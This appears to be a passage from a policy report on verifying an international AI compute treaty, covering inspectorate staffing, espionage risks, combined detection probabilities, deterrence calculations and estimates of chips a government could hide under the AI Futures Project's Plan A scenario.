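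Hiring from the industry also creates conflicts of interest. Inspectors should sell any shares in AI and chip companies before they start. After leaving, they should wait a year before working for a company they inspected. The inspectorate would have to pay them for that year, or few engineers would accept the condition.

Limiting tenure makes this problem worse. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which stops people from settling into a post and opens places to more nationalities. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already drives out expertise. With 600 inspectors, it would force out at least 86 a year, many of whom would spend their last year looking for work in the industry they inspect. An AI inspectorate could limit its specialists to five years, because their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and let people who maintain seals and accounts stay much longer.

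Governments also want a say in who enters their sites, and IAEA members can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several, who the agency's head said were about a third of its most experienced inspectors for that country. An AI treaty could let each party reject up to a tenth of the inspectors each year, but never after a visit has been announced. With 600 inspectors, a party could reject 60, including all 40 specialists, so the limit should apply separately to each type of job.

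Mixed teams would reduce the need for vetoes. The United States would hardly trust a finding about China from a team with no Americans, and China would have the same concern about findings on the United States. A team of six inspecting one party could have two members from the other party and four from third countries, with one of the four in charge.

### Reporting facts and judging guilt

The IAEA's inspectors report what they could and couldn't establish, and its board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its agreement. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, a step that the *U.S. Statement* (2025) called "long overdue". Nineteen members voted for the resolution, while China and Russia voted against it. The agency's staff used much more careful language in January 2026. According to an IAEA report (2026), they told Iran that without reports and access the agency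 "would not be able to conclude" that no declared material had been diverted.

The OPCW went further in 2018, when its members voted to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. OPCW (2026) lists four reports that name Syrian government forces. Naming them stopped Syria from using doubt about who was responsible to avoid blame, but it also drew the organization into a political fight with Russia.

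Under the reference agreement, an undeclared cluster is a breach in itself, so the main question left would be who was responsible. Norland's government could blame a smuggler or a rogue company. The inspectors should therefore report who owned the chips, who paid for the electricity and who refused them entry, and leave each government to judge intent. Sending the report to all host countries after 30 days would make it harder for either party to misrepresent what the inspectors found.

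### Spies, leaks and capture

An inspectorate that holds secrets about leading AI laboratories would be an obvious target. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from a car parked nearby. Demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021. For 2026, the organisation's members put €1.75 million, about 2 percent of the budget, into a fund for cybersecurity and physical protection.

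An AI inspectorate would need very strong computer security. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and the inspectorate should assume that its own computers are no more secure. They also propose a data center checked by both parties, which the inspectorate might use. They suggest placing it in a neutral country and letting either party wipe the machines in an emergency.

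The inspectorate's simplest protection against theft is to hold little worth stealing. Both governments would already have the full register, so the most damaging thefts would be of whistleblowers' names, inspectors' notes about laboratories and the schedule of random visits. A violator who had the schedule could pause a run and hide the evidence before each visit. If the inspectorate drew each site by lot shortly before the team left, there would be no schedule to steal.

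Some of the staff would probably be spies. If one in 200 worked secretly for a government, an inspectorate of 1,120 would have five or six spies. The OPCW's job description for its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* puts that director in charge of the confidential registry, while a separate director runs the inspections. An AI inspectorate could divide access further, so that an analyst assigned to ten sites could leak information about only those ten. It could also require one person from each party and one from a third country to open the most sensitive files together.

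Capture is harder to notice because nobody has to steal anything. An inspector who hopes for a job at an AI company may accept a weak explanation, and a director worried about the budget may delay requesting a visit. The inspectorate could publish how many discrepancies it closed in each country without a full explanation, which would help show whether it had become more lenient with one of them. The panel from other countries could also borrow Melman's idea of test letters. It could secretly arrange for a few data center owners to misstate their chip counts, then see whether inspectors found and reported the errors.

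## Combining the channels to estimate detection and deterrence

Each channel can miss a hidden cluster, so an inspectorate's founders would want to know the chance that at least one detects it. The table gives an invented chance for each of five channels of finding a hidden cluster in Norland within a year.

| Channel | Average violator | Secretive violator | Careless violator |
|---|---|---|---|
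| Images and electricity records | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Chip accounts and trade records | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Interviews | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Intelligence | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Employees' reports | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one of the five | 90% if the channels are independent | 41% | 99.7% |

If the channels are independent, the chance that all five miss the cluster is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 10 percent. The chance that at least one detects it is therefore about 90 percent.

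Suppose that half of all violators are secretive and half are careless. Each channel is as good as before on average, but the overall chance of detection falls to about 70 percent, halfway between 41 percent for secretive violators and 99.7 percent for careless ones. It falls because the channels now tend to fail together. Several catch the careless violator when one would be enough, while the secretive violator often escapes all five.

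### Why channels fail together

A small site has less visible cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it also employs fewer people and attracts less public attention. A government that owns the grid company, runs the customs service and chooses the engineers can weaken several channels at once. Some channels also depend on others. A challenge inspection needs a lead, so it mostly confirms what another channel has found and should not count as a separate chance of detection.

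Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent" and say that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. The methods differ, but a government could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by staffing a project with its most loyal engineers.

Adding more channels of the same kind helps little. If each had a 10 percent chance of detecting a secretive violator, it would take 22 to reach a combined chance of 90 percent. A single channel that secrecy could not weaken would help much more. If one of the five kept a 50 percent chance, the combined chance would rise from 41 to 67 percent. Foreign suppliers' sales records might be such a channel because Norland cannot alter them, though they would not cover chips that Norland makes itself.

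Assuming an even split between secretive and careless violators is also optimistic, because governments choose how careful to be. One that planned to break a treaty with inspections would presumably choose secrecy. A treaty designer should therefore plan for something closer to 41 percent than 70 percent.

### What a year without findings proves

Suppose inspectors start with a 10 percent suspicion that Norland has a hidden cluster, then search for a year and find nothing. If the channels never raise false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

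suspicion × chance of missing it ÷ (suspicion × chance of missing it + 1 − suspicion)

| | Independent channels | Half of violators are secretive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10% | 10% |
| After one year without findings | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| After two years without findings | 0.1% | 1.9% |

When the channels are correlated, the second year adds much less reassurance than the first. The first year would have exposed nearly every careless violator, so if Norland is still hiding a cluster, it is almost certainly secretive. A second search with the same methods would probably miss the cluster too.

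Then a thermal image shows that a textile mill is warmer than its production explains. Inspectors think they would see such a sign 60 percent of the time if Norland had a hidden cluster and 15 percent of the time if it didn't. Because the sign is four times as likely if there is a cluster, it multiplies the odds of one by four, from about 1-to-30 to about 4-to-30. The probability rises from 3.2 percent to 12 percent. That is enough to justify asking Norland a question and buying a second image, but far from enough to conclude that it breached the treaty.

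Even 12 percent may be too high, because a secretive government would try to hide the heat. If the sign were only one and a half times as likely with the cluster as without it, the probability would be less than 5 percent. Inspectors should estimate how likely each sign would be in both cases before they look for it, because they could easily adjust the estimates afterwards to fit a suspicion. Finding nothing can support a suspicion only if an innocent country would have been more likely than a guilty one to set off an alarm. Before the 2003 war, many analysts thought that finding nothing in Iraq supported their suspicions.

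The probability never reaches zero. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that domestic opponents of an agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

### How likely detection must be to deter

A government that considers cheating can compare what it would gain with what it would risk. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the violation, L the loss if somebody does, and *p* the chance of detection. Complying is worth zero in this comparison, and cheating is worth, on average,

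(1 − *p*)G − *p*L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

*p* > G ÷ (G + L)

The chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent if the gain and the penalty are equal, and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty.

With independent channels, a 90 percent chance of detection would deter Norland from any violation worth up to about nine times the penalty. A 41 percent chance would deter only violations worth less than 0.7 times the penalty. Each government knows how careful it intends to be, so it would weigh its own chance of detection rather than the 70 percent average.

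Deterrence depends on what the violator believes. A secret satellite that could find every cluster would not deter violators who hadn't heard of it, but revealing it would help them avoid it. The violator also has to expect a penalty, and North Korea's experience in 1993 would have given few governments reason to expect one. If only half of all detected violations led to a penalty, and violators otherwise kept their gains, a 90 percent chance of detection would deter no better than a 45 percent chance with a certain penalty.

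The condition is hardest to meet if a lead in AI could be decisive. A government might expect a secret model to give it lasting military dominance, and that gain could far outweigh the harm from sanctions or a chip embargo. If G were 99 times L, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99 percent, which the channels described here are unlikely to achieve even in combination. A decisive lead could also reduce L, because the other party might no longer be able to impose the penalty.

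The reference agreement has an advantage here over an agreement to stop development, because a secret training run could be worth much less to a violator. Under the reference agreement, both parties can train large models openly, so a secret run would surprise the other party but wouldn't necessarily give the violator a monopoly.

### Inspection games and detection goals

In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is fixed, but a violator can study how inspectors work and then choose where to cheat. Mathematicians have modeled such contests, called inspection games, since the 1960s.

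Suppose an inspectorate has one spare team each month. If the team checks declared sites, it has a 90 percent chance of catching an undeclared run at one of them. If it searches for hidden clusters, it has a 30 percent chance of finding one. The team should search for hidden clusters in three months out of four, chosen at random, so that Norland faces the same 22.5 percent chance of detection each month whichever way it cheats. Any other split would make one way of cheating safer. For example, if the team always checked declared sites, where it is most likely to catch cheating, Norland would hide its cluster.

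The IAEA's traditional goals set a probability of detecting the diversion of a given amount of nuclear material by a deadline. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month, or within three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

An AI inspectorate could set its goals the same way. The amount would be a number of chips, and the deadline would be the time those chips need for a forbidden run, minus the time the other party needs to respond. The next table allows 30 days for the response and spreads the yearly chances of detection evenly over time.

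| Hidden H100s | Time to complete the run | Time left for detection | Chance of timely detection at 41% a year | At 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19 months | 18 months | 55% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 260 days | 31% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 28 days | 4% | 16% |

These figures are too low for the largest cluster, which would be easier to find than a small one. They also leave out the months before the run, when the violator buys chips and fits out a building. Even so, a 90 percent yearly chance of detection can be of little use against a violation that takes two months.

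Late detection also weakens deterrence. A violator that has already finished its model keeps the gain even if it is penalized, so cheating is worth G − *p*L. If the gain is as large as the penalty, even certain detection doesn't make this negative.

### "Agreements Have a Clock"

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan argues that the time available for detection shrinks as an agreement goes on. Gan modeled a pause in frontier AI development like the one in *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In that scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume development in 2040.

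In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months. During a pause, both sides' capabilities stay the same, but their computing capacity doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing capacity doubles the speed of research. A secret program that began one year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7 months.

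The second part of the model is a game with these invented payoffs for each country:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Compared with a mutual pause, a violator gains 0.7 if it succeeds. If the other country detects the violation in time, both race and the violator loses 1.5. Deterrence therefore requires a chance of timely detection of at least 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent, which matches Gan's result.

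Monitors have to reach that 32 percent before the violator catches up. At the start of the pause, that requires monitoring that would produce 0.032 findings a month against a continuing violation. After two years, it requires 0.067 a month. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056. The required rate passes that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost.

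| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

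In the Norland example, the five channels together have a 41 percent chance each year of detecting a secretive violator, which is equivalent to 0.044 findings a month. By Gan's figures, that rate would deter a violation for almost a year.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs. The model assumes that findings are always true, and its cost of monitoring leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the model's simulation the leader resumes work and still reaches the final milestone first. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so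 its threat to respond isn't credible.

Deterrence is also a modest goal. At 32 percent, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

The argument about growing computing power is more convincing than the dates because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. But it applies mainly to a government that uses its declared data centers for forbidden work, since Gan assumes the secret program has the follower's full and growing research capacity. A hidden cluster that received no new chips would speed up only as its algorithms improved.

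At signing, a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 290 days to complete a training run forbidden by the reference agreement. If the cluster grew at Gan's rate, it would have the equivalent of 40,000 H100s a year later. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, it could then reach the same capability in about 24 days. The inspectorate would therefore have to visit more often even if nobody broke the rules.

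### Hidden chips in Plan A

Plan A lets computing capacity grow while limiting improvements in algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Tom Davidson, a critic cited by AI Futures Project, calls the additional chips "dry tinder" that governments could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, hidden projects would have too few chips to get far. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of those go to AI research and development, so the secret project has 0.5 percent as many as everyone else uses for that purpose.

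The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began a competent effort a year before the agreement. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't account for chips that later searches might find. The hidden project in the story is a third the size of the median estimate.

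The AI Futures Project expects the initial search to find 98.5 percent of the 200 million existing chips, which would leave 3 million missing. This estimate is based on how concentrated the chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, most are in enormous data centers that would be hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

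| Figure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 78 percent of leading chips traced to an owner, 15 percent to a building | Epoch AI's public sources and estimates, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029 | A projection |
| 0.1 to 1.4 percent diverted | Judgment, assuming competent American policies |
| 98.5 percent of chips found | Judgment about how well governments could use sales records |
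| 500,000 chips in the secret project | A choice made for the story |

The estimate could still be right despite the gap between 78 percent and 98.5 percent, because Epoch's researchers worked from outside, while the governments in Plan A can order companies to disclose their records. But those governments would also have to find the buildings, and nobody has tested how well they could do this against a state that had a year to prepare. The AI Futures Project calls its analysis a "best guess" and says its team members had different intuitions about it.

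Another judgment is how much a hidden project could achieve. The paper estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make rapid AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern held, a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research computing would progress about 60 times more slowly. The paper attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

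The same 500,000 chips would seriously undermine the reference agreement. If they were H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six days. Plan A can tolerate a small hidden share because it depends on the secret project's progress relative to everyone else's, while the reference agreement sets a fixed limit that even a tiny share of the world's chips can exceed.

Plan A also relies on better future methods for finding hidden projects, especially lie detectors and AI audits that protect private data, neither of which is ready yet.

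Governments could replace some of these judgments with data before signing a treaty. One country could secretly buy 1,000 AI chips, install them in an ordinary factory and let an ally's analysts look for them. After a few dozen trials with different levels of secrecy, the organizers could estimate how often each channel finds the chips and whether satellites, trade records and informants tend to miss the same sites.
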